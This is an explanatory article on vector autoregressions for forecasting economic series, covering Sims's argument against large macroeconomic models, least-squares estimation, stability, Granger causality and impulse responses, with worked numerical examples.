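# Vector autoregression for forecasting several series together: feedback, impulse responses and the cost of many lags

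## What a vector autoregression is and why it was proposed

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model for forecasting several time series together. It has one linear equation for each series, which regresses that series on recent past values of every series in the set. For example, a VAR for inflation, output growth and a short-term interest rate predicts next quarter's inflation from the last few quarters of all three, and predicts growth and the interest rate from the same past values.

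Economists use VARs to make forecasts and to trace how a disturbance in one part of an economy spreads to the rest. The American economist Christopher Sims, who shared the 2011 Nobel prize in economics with Thomas Sargent and died in March 2026, established the method in macroeconomics. His work changed how central banks and governments understand the economy, according to Princeton University's *Christopher Sims, revolutionary macroeconomist, Nobel laureate and generous mentor, dies at 83* (2026). Neural networks are now an alternative to VARs for forecasting, but Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, still call the VAR the natural starting point for many problems, especially those with few series.

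### One series and its own past

The simplest case has a single series. A univariate autoregression is a regression of that series on its own past values:

y_t = c + a_1 y_(t-1) + ... + a_p y_(t-p) + u_t

Here y_t is the value in period t, say this quarter's inflation rate. The past values on the right are its lags, so y_(t-1) is last quarter's inflation, and p is the number of lags. The coefficients a_1 to a_p are fixed weights on those lags, and c is a constant. The one-step forecast error, u_t, is the part of this quarter's inflation that the earlier quarters did not predict. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with its own past values.

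The forecaster has to estimate the weights, normally by ordinary least squares. Any trial set of weights gives a prediction, and so an error, for each of the T periods in the sample. Least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Because the errors are squared, an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

Suppose that a regression with one lag gives c = 0.5 and a_1 = 0.8, and that inflation is now 4 per cent. The forecast for next quarter is 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7. To forecast two quarters ahead, the forecaster puts 3.7 into the equation in place of the value not yet known and gets 3.46. Repeating this step brings the forecast down towards the long-run mean of 2.5, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each quarter.

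A series like this one is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the correlations between its values at different dates stay the same over time. Whether a series is stationary depends on the coefficient. With a_1 = 1 and c = 0 the equation becomes a random walk, in which each value equals the previous value plus an unpredictable step. A random walk does not return to a mean, every disturbance has a permanent effect, and the best forecast at any horizon is today's value. The typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it doubles when the horizon is four times as long. With a coefficient of 0.8, the error levels off at about 1.7 times the one-step error. Many economic series, including price levels and interest rates, behave enough like random walks for this difference to matter.

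### The system of equations

Forecasters seldom need one number. The textbook chapter *Additional Topics in Time Series Regression* introduces the VAR by pointing out that they must predict unemployment, growth and interest rates as well as inflation, and that a single model for all of them helps to keep the forecasts consistent with one another. The general equation looks like the one above, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers:

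y_t = c + A_1 y_(t-1) + ... + A_p y_(t-p) + u_t, where u_t has covariance matrix Σ

For the three-series example, the symbols hold the following:

- y_t is a column of n = 3 numbers: inflation, output growth and the interest rate in period t.
- c is a column of three constants, one per equation.
- A_1 is a 3 × 3 table of coefficients on last period's values. Its first row belongs to the inflation equation and holds the weights on lagged inflation, lagged growth and the lagged interest rate. A_2 to A_p do the same for more distant lags.
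- u_t is a column of three one-step forecast errors, called innovations.
- Σ is a 3 × 3 table that describes the size of the innovations and how they move together. The diagonal holds their variances and the other cells their covariances.

Written out with one lag, the inflation equation is

inflation_t = c_1 + a_11 inflation_(t-1) + a_12 growth_(t-1) + a_13 rate_(t-1) + u_1t

and the other two equations have the same right-hand side with different coefficients. Delete the terms in a_12 and a_13 and what remains is the univariate autoregression. The whole difference between the two models therefore lies in the cross terms, which let one series help to predict another.

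No current values appear on the right-hand side. Econometricians call this version the reduced form, and Stock and Watson (2001) used it for their forecasts in *Vector Autoregressions*. Because every equation has the same regressors, estimating each one separately by ordinary least squares is as efficient as estimating them jointly. The innovations can still be correlated across equations. For example, inflation and the interest rate may often exceed their forecasts in the same quarter. Σ measures this correlation but does not identify its cause.

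### Testing on data the model has not seen

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model forecasts well, because adding a lag or a series can never worsen a least-squares fit. Forecasters therefore judge a model out of sample, on observations they did not use to estimate it. Stock and Watson, for example, took quarterly US data from 1960 onward on inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate (the interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers). They estimated a VAR with four lags on the data up to a given quarter and forecast two, four and eight quarters ahead. They then added the next quarter's data, estimated the model again and made new forecasts, repeating this from 1985 to 2000.

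Such a test only approximates real forecasting. Stock and Watson used statistical agencies' revised figures, which nobody had at the time. Choosing the number of lags and other settings can also let information from the test period into the forecasts. Chen and Wang guard against this by splitting the data chronologically into one stretch for estimation, a second for choosing settings, and a third that the forecaster doesn't use until those choices are final.

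Forecasters usually summarize the errors with the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), which is the square root of the average squared error. It is in the units of the series, so an RMSFE of 0.7 for inflation means a typical miss of about 0.7 percentage points. Whether that is good depends on how hard the series was to predict in those years, so forecasters divide the model's RMSFE by that of a simple benchmark over the same dates. A ratio below 1 means that the model was more accurate than the benchmark.

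Two benchmarks are standard for judging VAR forecasts. The no-change forecast repeats the latest value. It has no coefficients to estimate and is the right forecast if the series is a random walk, so a model that cannot beat it gains no accuracy from the past data. The univariate autoregression is a more informative comparison for a VAR because it already uses the series' own history, so any further gain must come from the other series.

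Dividing the errors that Stock and Watson report gives these ratios:

| Series | Quarters ahead | VAR relative to no change | VAR relative to univariate autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Inflation | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment | 2 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Unemployment | 4 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment | 8 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Interest rate | 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
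| Interest rate | 4 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Interest rate | 8 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The VAR's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Compared with a no-change forecast, the VAR cuts the error by at least 14 per cent in every case except inflation at eight quarters. Compared with the autoregression, it clearly improves forecasts of the interest rate, and of unemployment two years ahead, but makes almost no difference in the other cases. Stock and Watson concluded that the VAR matched or improved on the autoregression, which is fair if one ignores differences of 0.01 percentage points in unemployment. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because sixteen years contain only eight non-overlapping eight-quarter periods.

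### The quarrel with the large models

In the 1970s, many macroeconomic forecasts came from models with dozens or hundreds of equations. Their builders wrote the equations for consumption, wages, the demand for some financial asset and so on one at a time, choosing which variables to include in each. Leaving a variable out of an equation amounts to assuming that its coefficient is zero.

Besides keeping the equations short, these exclusions helped economists distinguish one relationship from another. Economists cannot separate the behaviour of farmers from that of consumers using only data on the price and quantity of grain, because every observed price reflects both. But if the weather affects supply and not demand, they can use the price changes that follow the weather to estimate how consumers respond. Econometricians call this identification, and the large models relied on many such exclusions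 to achieve it.

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, called the identification of these models "incredible", meaning literally unbelievable. He granted that the grain example was sound and that large models contained a few equally good restrictions, but there were far too few for the number of equations. The same households choose how much to consume, how much to work and which assets to hold, so economic theory implies that a variable that matters for one of these choices belongs, in principle, in the equations for all of them.

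Expectations made the exclusions even harder to defend. The temperature in Brazil does not affect Americans' taste for coffee, but an American who reads about a frost there may stock up before the price rises, so the weather can shift demand as well as supply. Christiano (2012) uses the same example in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions* to explain the problem with the exclusions.

Sims also objected to the variables that were taken as given from outside the models. One version of the FRB-MIT model, a large model of the US economy, had more than 90 of these, while most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Many were treated this way by default. The price of imported raw materials was taken as given because explaining it would have taken too much work. The Federal Reserve's discount rate was taken as given because it was a policy instrument, although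 policymakers plainly react to the economy.

Sims still had to explain why the large models forecast tolerably well. He argued that forecasting does not need identification, and that even a false restriction can improve forecasts when a model has many coefficients and the restriction is not too far from the truth. The modellers had kept their equations small by excluding variables, and he suspected that a more systematic way of keeping them small would work better still.

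### Sims's alternative

He proposed treating all the variables alike. Each series gets an equation containing the lags of every series, and the economist estimates the coefficients from the data alone. Theory then supplies hypotheses to test on the fitted system. Cooley and LeRoy, in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics*, describe the practice as using prior information only to choose the variables and the number of lags.

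The idea was circulating in Minneapolis before Sims's paper came out. Sims taught at the University of Minnesota from 1970 to 1990 and developed his work on VARs in those years, according to the university's *Remembering Christopher Sims, Pioneering Macroeconomist (1942-2026)* (2026). Sargent (1979) presented the method in the quarterly review of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, under a title that makes the break with the large models clear, *Estimating Vector Autoregressions Using Methods Not Based on Explicit Economic Theories*. Christiano recalls that a version of the approach soon became the analytical basis for the monetary policy briefings of the bank's president.

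Sims's own system had six quarterly series: the money supply, real gross national product, unemployment, wages, the price level and import prices. He fitted it separately to the United States for 1949 to 1975 and to West Germany for 1958 to 1976. Every series except unemployment was in logarithms, and each equation included a time trend. He tried eight lags, could not reject a restriction to four, and used four.

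Even so, Sims's tests for both countries decisively rejected the assumption, common in estimating wage and price equations, that wages and prices do not affect the rest of the economy. Unemployment, which was central to the usual wage equation, had little effect on wages, whereas the money supply affected them directly. However, the import price equation changed markedly over time, most visibly around the commodity boom of 1973–74.

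A vector autoregression with six series and four lags has 144 lag coefficients. Sims recognized that this number grows with the square of the number of series and soon uses up the information in the data, so larger systems would need some further constraint. He called the best form of constraint an open problem and suggested either models that limit how the series depend on one another or Bayesian methods that combine the data with prior beliefs about the coefficients. His doctoral student Robert Litterman pursued the Bayesian approach and developed what became known as the Minnesota prior.

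### Two uses, two sets of demands

Sims did not list his 144 coefficients. They were hard to interpret individually because the weights on successive lags tended to swing between positive and negative, and the equations fed into one another. To describe the system, he disturbed one equation at a time and plotted how all six series responded over the following quarters. The same fitted equations can also produce forecasts.

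A forecaster needs the constants and lag coefficients, plus Σ to measure the range of uncertainty. The regressions estimate all of these without any theory about what causes what, because only the total forecast error matters, not its sources. Tracing the effects of a disturbance requires further assumptions because the innovations are correlated. An unexpected rise in the interest rate usually coincides with news about inflation and output, and the data alone cannot separate a change in monetary policy from that news. Stock and Watson judged VARs to be powerful and reliable for forecasting and for describing data, but thought causal questions were inherently harder because no purely statistical tool can settle them.

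The two uses also differ in how much harm a wrong coefficient does. Suppose the true weight on a lagged interest rate in the inflation equation is 0.05, and the sample is so short that the estimate typically misses by 0.2. A forecaster does better to set the weight to zero, because zero misses by only 0.05. But an economist who wants to know how interest rates affect inflation would then be removing part of the effect under study.

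## How the equations carry feedback from one series to another

Feedback enters a VAR through the cross terms, the coefficients on the lags of the other series. Two series and one lag are enough to show how it works. Take output growth and a short-term interest rate, both quarterly and both in deviations from their long-run means, so that the constants drop out. With coefficients invented for illustration, the equations are

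growth_t = 0.5 growth_(t-1) − 0.2 rate_(t-1) + u_1t

rate_t = 0.3 growth_(t-1) + 0.6 rate_(t-1) + u_2t

or, in matrix form, A_1 = [[0.5, −0.2], [0.3, 0.6]]. Growth one point above its mean adds 0.3 points to the forecast of next quarter's rate, as one would expect if the central bank tightens policy in a boom. A rate one point above its mean takes 0.2 points off the forecast of next quarter's growth.

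Suppose that growth is now 2 points above its mean and the rate is 1 point above. The forecast of next quarter's growth is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, and the forecast of the rate is 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2. Putting these two numbers back into the equations gives the forecasts for the quarter after, and so on:

| Quarters ahead | Growth | Interest rate | Growth with the cross terms set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
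| 0 (now) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.112 | 0.624 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.181 | 0.341 | 0.125 |
| 5 | −0.159 | 0.150 | 0.063 |
| 6 | −0.109 | 0.043 | 0.031 |

The cross terms make growth fall faster, drop below its mean in the third quarter and reach its lowest point in the fourth. Without them, the gap between growth and its mean would halve each quarter, and growth would never cross the mean. Growth drops below its mean because the interest rate declines slowly. Two quarters ahead, growth is almost back at its mean, but the rate is still 0.96 points above its own mean, so the growth equation for the third quarter adds 0.08 points for past growth and subtracts 0.19 for the past rate.

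### Direct and indirect effects

Each coefficient in A_1 describes a direct effect, one that takes a single period. Over two periods an effect can also travel through another series. The two-quarter growth forecast of 0.16 is the sum of four routes from today's values:

- growth to growth to growth: 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.50
- growth to the rate to growth: −0.2 × 0.3 × 2 = −0.12
- the rate to growth to growth: 0.5 × −0.2 × 1 = −0.10
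- the rate to the rate to growth: −0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = −0.12

The second route is the feedback loop, in which high growth today holds back later growth by raising the interest rate in between.

With a third series in the system, one series can affect another entirely indirectly. Suppose unemployment is added, with weights of 0.7 on its own lag, −0.4 on lagged growth and zero on the lagged interest rate, and the other two equations stay the same. Today's interest rate has no influence on the forecast of next quarter's unemployment. But a rate one point higher lowers next quarter's growth forecast by 0.2, which raises the unemployment forecast for the quarter after that by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A zero coefficient in a VAR therefore rules out an effect only at one period ahead.

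### Regressions that run one way

An ordinary regression of growth on its own lag and the lagged interest rate is the first equation of the example. It is enough to forecast growth one quarter ahead, because today's rate is known. Forecasting two quarters ahead requires next quarter's rate, which the regression does not predict.

If the forecaster assumes that the rate will stay 1 point above its mean, the growth forecasts become 0.8, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.25, and keep falling towards −0.4. The full system brings growth back to its mean because its second equation lowers the rate as growth weakens. A better outside forecast of the rate would help, but it would still have to be consistent with the growth forecast it feeds into.

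Hyndman and Athanasopoulos make the same point with consumption and income in their textbook *Forecasting*. A regression of consumption on income lets income affect consumption, but not the reverse. But just before Christmas 2008, the Australian government made cash payments to households. Retailers reported strong sales, which stimulated the economy and raised incomes. A VAR has an equation for each series, so it can represent influence in both directions and forecast both series.

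Sometimes it is right to assume that influence runs only one way. Rainfall affects harvests but not the reverse, so rainfall can be forecast separately without losing anything. In *Vector autoregressive models*, Lütkepohl warns that giving every variable its own equation often leads to too many coefficients, imprecise estimates and poor forecasts, and suggests leaving some variables unmodelled where the context allows it.

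### Estimating the equations

In practice the coefficients are unknown. Lütkepohl (2005), in *Estimation of Vector Autoregressive Processes*, collects the whole sample in one matrix equation, Y = BZ + U. Each of the T columns of Y holds one period's values of the n series. The matching column of Z holds a 1 and the p lags of every series, B holds all the constants and lag coefficients, and U holds the innovations. The least squares estimate is

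B̂ = Y Z′ (Z Z′)^(−1)

where the prime means that rows and columns change places. Row 1 of B̂ depends only on Z and on row 1 of Y, so the estimates for the growth equation are the same whether or not the forecaster estimates the interest rate equation alongside it.

This result holds even though the innovations of the two equations are correlated. When equations have different regressors, the errors in one can help to estimate another. Generalized least squares uses this by weighting the squared errors and their cross products with the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the innovations. In a VAR the weights cancel, leaving the ordinary least squares estimates. Least squares makes the residuals of the interest rate equation uncorrelated, within the sample, with every regressor in that equation. The growth equation has the same regressors, so adding those residuals as another regressor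 would leave its existing coefficients unchanged.

Lütkepohl credits this result to Arnold Zellner. If the innovations are normally distributed, equation-by-equation least squares also gives the maximum likelihood estimate. The equivalence generally no longer holds when the forecaster drops some lags from one equation but keeps them in another, and joint estimation may then be more precise.

The residuals also provide the estimate of Σ. For each pair of equations, the forecaster multiplies the two residuals of each period together, adds up the products and divides by T, or by T − np − 1 to allow for the np + 1 coefficients in each equation. In the running example, let

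Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1.25]]

The covariance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between the two innovations.

Part of this correlation may come from the length of the period. If the central bank responds to growth a month later, monthly data will show the response as a lag coefficient, but in quarterly data much of it will appear in Σ. Granger (1969) noted in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* that many apparently simultaneous links between economic series might disappear if the series were recorded more often. He also warned that a one-way influence can look like feedback when the interval between observations is too long.

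Lütkepohl estimated a system of this kind for the growth rates of West German investment, disposable income and consumption, using two lags and 73 quarterly observations ending in 1978. Of the 12 coefficients that link one series to another's past values, only two had t-ratios above 2 in absolute value. These were the coefficients on income one and two quarters earlier in the consumption equation, estimated at 0.23 and 0.36. Most of the others were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

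### Several lags and stability

With more than one lag, stacking the recent values into a longer column turns the system back into one with a single lag. Econometricians call the result the companion form. For two lags and no constants it is

[y_t ; y_(t-1)] = F [y_(t-1) ; y_(t-2)] + [u_t ; 0], with F = [[A_1, A_2], [I, 0]]

where the semicolon means "stacked on top of", I is the identity matrix and 0 stands for zeros. The top row is the VAR itself. The bottom row states only that y_(t-1) equals itself, which keeps last period's values available for the next step. In general F has np rows and np columns, so the West German system has a 6 × 6 companion matrix.

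For a single series with one lag, a disturbance dies out if the coefficient lies between −1 and 1. In a VAR, the eigenvalues of F take the place of that coefficient. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which F multiplies some pattern of values across the stacked series by λ in one period. *Applications of Vector Autoregressions in Their Scalar Autoregressive Component Form* (Krippner, 2024) shows that a VAR can be rewritten as np separate first-order autoregressions, each with one eigenvalue as its coefficient. The VAR is stable if every eigenvalue has a modulus, or absolute size, below 1. An eigenvalue equal to 1 gives a disturbance a permanent effect, as in a random walk.

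The running example has one lag, so F is simply A_1, and the eigenvalues solve

λ² − 1.1λ + 0.36 = 0

which gives λ = 0.55 ± 0.24i, where i is the square root of −1. The modulus is √(0.55² + 0.24²) = 0.6, so the system is stable. A complex pair like this produces cycles. Here a full cycle takes about 15 quarters, while the size of the swings shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each quarter. By the time half a cycle has passed, only about 2 per cent of the original swing is left, which is why the forecasts show one visible overshoot and then almost nothing.

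The opposite signs of the cross terms cause the cycle. With two series and one lag, cross terms of the same sign always give real eigenvalues, because a rise in either series then pushes the other up, or a rise in either pushes the other down. Such terms can also destabilize the system. If the own-lag coefficients stay at 0.5 and 0.6 but both cross terms are 0.6, the larger eigenvalue is 1.15, and any departure from the mean grows without limit in the forecasts. Each series would be stable without the other, so inspecting the equations one at a time cannot reveal the instability.

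Textbooks often state the condition as a requirement that every root z of det(I − A_1 z − ... − A_p z^p) = 0 be larger than 1 in modulus. These roots are the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues, so the two conditions are the same. In Lütkepohl's West German system the smallest root has a modulus of 1.75, so the largest eigenvalue has a modulus of 0.57.

### Forecasts further ahead and their errors

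The general rule for a forecast h periods ahead, made at date T, is

ŷ_(T+h) = c + A_1 ŷ_(T+h-1) + ... + A_p ŷ_(T+h-p)

with actual values in place of forecasts for dates up to T. For the running example this amounts to multiplying today's values by A_1 a total of h times. If the coefficients are known and the innovations are independent over time, no other forecast based on the same past values has a smaller mean squared error. (A forecaster can instead run a separate regression for each horizon.)

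The forecast error accumulates as innovations arrive and pass through the equations. One quarter ahead, the growth error is just the innovation, with variance 1. Two quarters ahead, it consists of the second quarter's innovation plus what remains of the first quarter's:

growth error = u_1,T+2 + 0.5 u_1,T+1 − 0.2 u_2,T+1

Its variance is 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.04 × 1.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.2. The last term, which subtracts 0.1, comes from the correlation between the innovations. When growth is unexpectedly high, the rate is usually unexpectedly high too, and the higher rate offsets part of the surprise's effect on growth in the following quarter. With uncorrelated innovations, the variance would be 1.3.

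For any number of series and lags, the covariance matrix of the h-step errors is

Σ(h) = Σ + Φ_1 Σ Φ_1′ + ... + Φ_(h-1) Σ Φ_(h-1)′

where Φ_i is the n × n block in the top left corner of F multiplied by itself i times. These matrices are also the system's impulse responses to innovations. In the example Φ_1 is A_1, and the growth variance rises from 1.2 at two quarters to 1.25 at three, levelling off at 1.32. The interest rate is more persistent, so its variance rises further, from 1.25 to 2.44. The overshoot in the growth forecast, never more than 0.2 points below the mean, is therefore small beside a typical error of more than 1 point.

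Feedback can also affect the path of growth without improving its forecasts much. A one-lag autoregression for growth alone, fitted to a very long sample from this system, would have a coefficient of about 0.42 instead of 0.5. High growth tends to coincide with a high interest rate, so the coefficient on past growth includes some of the rate's restraining effect, which partly makes up for leaving the rate out. The one-quarter-ahead error variance is 1.09 for the autoregression and 1 for the VAR, so the VAR's RMSFE is 0.96 times the autoregression's.

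All these variances treat the coefficients as known, but estimating them adds error. In a simulation, Lütkepohl generated 1,000 samples of 30 observations from a two-series VAR with two lags. Forecast intervals meant to contain the next value 95 per cent of the time contained it about 90 per cent of the time when he ignored the estimation error, and about 93 per cent when he allowed for it approximately. With 100 observations, the difference almost disappeared.

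His West German forecasts show how wide such intervals can be. For the first quarter of 1979, the system predicted that investment would fall by 1.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 9.5 percentage points, and that consumption would grow by 2.2 per cent, plus or minus 1.9 points.

### Granger causality

The cross terms can also be used to test whether one series helps to predict another. Granger defined a series Y as causing X if, given all other available information, the variance of the error in predicting X is smaller with Y's past than without it. If each series causes the other in this sense, there is feedback between them. Granger recognized that nobody can use all available information, so the working definition refers to a specified set of series and usually to linear forecasts.

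In a VAR, Y does not Granger-cause X one period ahead if every lag of Y has a zero coefficient in the equation for X. The standard test estimates that equation twice, with and without those lags, and compares the sums of squared residuals:

F = [(S_0 − S_1) / q] / [S_1 / (T − np − 1)]

Here S_0 is the sum without the lags of Y, S_1 is the sum with them, and q is the number of coefficients set to zero. A large value means that dropping the lags worsens the fit by more than chance would explain. The Wald test instead measures how far the q estimated coefficients are from zero, relative to their sampling errors and correlations. Its statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom in large samples, and dividing it by q gives the F statistic above. Both versions test the lags jointly, because none may be significant individually when successive lags carry similar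 information. The usual critical values can fail when the series behave like random walks.

Lütkepohl, for example, tested whether past income and consumption help to predict West German investment. The F statistic was 1.59, below the 5 per cent critical value of about 2.5, so he could not reject the hypothesis that they do not. For the US system of inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate, Stock and Watson report these p-values, each the probability of so large a statistic if the lags in question truly had zero coefficients:

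| Lags of | In the inflation equation | In the unemployment equation | In the interest rate equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | – | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Unemployment | 0.02 | – | 0.00 |
| Interest rate | 0.27 | 0.01 | – |

Unemployment and the interest rate help to predict each other, so there is feedback between them. The interest rate does not significantly help to predict inflation one quarter ahead, but it may help at longer horizons because it helps to predict unemployment, which in turn helps to predict inflation.

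Dufour, Pelletier and Renault (2005), in *Short run and long run causality in time series*, developed tests for such delayed effects. Their method regresses the value h periods ahead on the current and past values of all the series and tests the relevant coefficients, adjusting for the correlation between errors at overlapping horizons. For n series with p lags, checking the first (n − 2)p + 1 horizons is enough to establish that one series does not help to predict another at any horizon. Two series require one horizon, whatever the number of lags, and Stock and Watson's three series with four lags require five.

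A significant Granger-causality test does not guarantee better forecasts, because it measures fit within the sample. Lagged interest rates are significant in Stock and Watson's unemployment equation, yet their VAR forecast unemployment no better than the univariate autoregression two or four quarters ahead. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), studying advertising and consumption, argued that out-of-sample forecasting performance is the best evidence about Granger causality.

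### Why predictive relevance is not causation

A series can help predict another without affecting it. Share prices may fall before a recession because investors expect lower profits. The prices would then Granger-cause output even if they had no effect on it. Likewise, the coefficient of −0.2 in the running example does not mean that a central bank would lower growth by 0.2 if it raised the rate by one point, since past increases may have coincided with bad news for growth. Chen and Wang also distinguish predictive relevance from the effect of a policy.

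The result also depends on which series are in the system. *Granger causality*, an article on the concept, criticizes the usual practice of dropping variables from a limited set, because Granger's original idea was to remove a variable's history from the joint behaviour of all variables. An omitted series can create Granger causality if it moves Y first and X later, because Y's past then helps predict X. In early VARs, for example, inflation rose after increases in the interest rate. Stock and Watson cite Sims's explanation that the Federal Reserve was responding to signs of future inflation that the small systems left out.

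Granger gave an example in which X equals last period's value of an unobserved series A plus noise, while Y and Z each equal the current value of A plus their own noise. Y and Z both help to predict X, though neither affects it. Under his definition, both still count as causes of X when both are in the system, although he wrote that neither would. This is because two noisy measurements of A predict X better than one. If A and the noises all have variance 1 and are independent over time, the variance of the forecast error for X is 2 with neither measurement, 1.5 with one and 1.33 with both. Y and Z stop helping only when A itself is added, which cuts the variance to 1.

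An omitted series can also hide a link. Suppose that an interest rate one point higher lowers next quarter's inflation by 0.5 points, but the central bank tends to set the rate one point higher when commodity prices indicate that inflation will be 0.5 points higher. If neither effect lasts beyond one quarter, the two cancel, and the rate seems to have no predictive value for inflation in a system without commodity prices. Adding commodity prices to the system separates the two effects.

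Even when a system includes the right series, inaccurate data can make the results misleading. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) proved that measurement noise can produce Granger causality where none exists in the underlying series, and so can filtering, which replaces each value with a weighted combination of present and past values. They also showed that the distortion from measurement noise is small when the noise is small relative to the series.

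## How an impulse response is computed and read

An impulse response is the difference between two forecasts of the same series, one with a one-time disturbance and one without it. In the example of growth and the interest rate, growth 2 points above its mean and a rate 1 point above its mean led to growth forecasts of 0.8, 0.16 and −0.112 for the next three quarters. Suppose growth had instead been 3 points above its mean, with the rate unchanged. The same equations would then give 1.3, 0.35 and −0.083. Subtracting the first set from the second leaves 0.5, 0.19 and 0.029, which are the responses of growth to a one-point innovation in growth after one, two and three quarters.

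The starting values affect both forecasts equally, so they drop out of the difference. In general, the response of series i to a unit innovation in series j, h periods later, is

E(y_(i,t+h) | u_(j,t) = 1, past) − E(y_(i,t+h) | u_(j,t) = 0, past)

where E stands for the expected value and the other innovations of period t are zero in both terms.

### The moving-average form

The same responses appear as coefficients when one writes the VAR in terms of its innovations. Take one lag and deviations from the mean, so that y_t = A_1 y_(t-1) + u_t. Replacing y_(t-1) with A_1 y_(t-2) + u_(t-1) gives

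y_t = u_t + A_1 u_(t-1) + A_1² y_(t-2)

and repeating the substitution pushes the last term further and further into the past. In a stable VAR that term shrinks to nothing. What remains is the moving-average form, which for any number of lags is

y_t = μ + u_t + Φ_1 u_(t-1) + Φ_2 u_(t-2) + ...

Here μ is the vector of the series' means. The entry in row i and column j of Φ_h is the response of series i to a unit innovation in series j h periods earlier. A system of n series therefore has n² responses at each horizon.

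With several lags, the matrices follow from tracing a single disturbance forward. Let every series stand at its mean until period 0, when the innovations u_0 arrive, and let no others follow. Then, in deviations from the mean,

y_0 = u_0

y_1 = A_1 y_0 = A_1 u_0

y_2 = A_1 y_1 + A_2 y_0 = (A_1 Φ_1 + A_2) u_0

and so on, which gives the recursion

Φ_h = A_1 Φ_(h-1) + A_2 Φ_(h-2) + ... + A_p Φ_(h-p)

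with Φ_0 = I and zeros for any Φ with a negative index. Standard software puts the estimated coefficients into this recursion, according to the textbook chapter *Multivariate Time Series*.

*New Introduction to Multiple Time Series Analysis* (Lütkepohl, 2005) works through a two-lag system for inflation and an interest rate, with A_1 = [[0.5, 0.1], [0.4, 0.5]] and A_2 = [[0, 0], [0.25, 0]]. One period after a unit innovation in inflation, the interest rate is 0.4 higher. The first lag alone would keep the response at 0.4 after two periods, but the second lag adds 0.25, so the response rises to 0.65 before it fades.

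With one lag, the recursion reduces to Φ_h = A_1 multiplied by itself h times. For growth and the interest rate, the first three matrices are

Φ_1 = [[0.5, −0.2], [0.3, 0.6]]

Φ_2 = [[0.19, −0.22], [0.33, 0.30]]

Φ_3 = [[0.029, −0.17], [0.255, 0.114]]

Each column is the path of both series after an innovation in one of them:

| Quarters later | Growth, after a growth innovation | Rate, after a growth innovation | Growth, after a rate innovation | Rate, after a rate innovation |
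|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.255 | −0.17 | 0.114 |
| 4 | −0.037 | 0.162 | −0.108 | 0.017 |
| 5 | −0.051 | 0.086 | −0.057 | −0.022 |
| 6 | −0.043 | 0.036 | −0.024 | −0.030 |

When growth comes in one point higher than forecast, half of the gain remains a quarter later and almost none after three quarters, and growth then dips slightly below its mean. The interest rate rises by a third of a point, peaks in the second quarter and then declines. When the interest rate comes in one point higher than forecast, growth is 0.2 points lower in the next quarter and 0.22 points lower in the one after. The rate loses 40 per cent of its rise in the first quarter and is back near its mean after four.

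### Reading a published chart

Published charts usually have one panel for each pair of series, with the horizon along the bottom and the response up the side. By convention, the disturbance is either one unit, such as one percentage point, or one standard deviation of the innovation, which represents a surprise of typical size. In the example, the interest rate innovation has a variance of 1.25 and so a standard deviation of 1.12. A chart on that scale would show growth falling by 0.22 points instead of 0.2 after one quarter.

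The size chosen for the surprise can change the impression a chart gives. Stock and Watson plot the responses to surprises of one percentage point in inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate. Their VAR's typical error one quarter ahead is 0.96 points for inflation but only 0.23 points for unemployment. A one-point surprise is therefore about the usual size for inflation but more than four times the usual size for unemployment.

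The next things to read are the sign of the response, its peak and the delay before the peak. A response can start at zero and still become important, like the interest rate's delayed effect on unemployment in the extended example. Lütkepohl proves that in a stable VAR, a response that is zero for the first p(n − 1) periods after the disturbance stays zero at all later horizons.

An impulse response may take years to return to zero, even in a stable VAR. In Stock and Watson's chart, an unexpected rise in inflation fades over about 24 quarters, and unemployment and interest rates stay higher for much of that time.

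If a series enters as a growth rate, its response describes growth, and the effect on the level is the running sum. Suppose that growth in the example is in per cent per quarter. After a one-point rate innovation, output is 0.2 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been after one quarter, 0.42 per cent lower after two and 0.59 per cent lower after three. The total over all horizons comes from the matrix

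(I − A_1 − ... − A_p)^(−1)

which here gives a permanent loss of 0.77 per cent. Growth returns to its mean, but output does not return to its old path.

*Multivariate Time Series* gives an example using US data, with six lags of output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, and an assumption that separates interest rate shocks from shocks to the other two. After an interest rate shock of one standard deviation, quarterly output growth is about 0.2 points lower in the second quarter and stays below normal for several more. The cumulated response shows output falling for about eight quarters, by roughly 0.6 per cent in all. Many authors call this cumulated curve "the impulse response" too, so it helps to check whether the vertical axis shows growth or the level.

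### What linearity implies

In a linear VAR, a two-point innovation has twice the effect of a one-point innovation, and changing an innovation's sign changes only the sign of its effect. The response is also the same in booms and recessions and throughout the sample, so one curve describes every case. As *Multivariate Time Series* points out, these properties follow from the form of the equations, and they may not hold in the economy.

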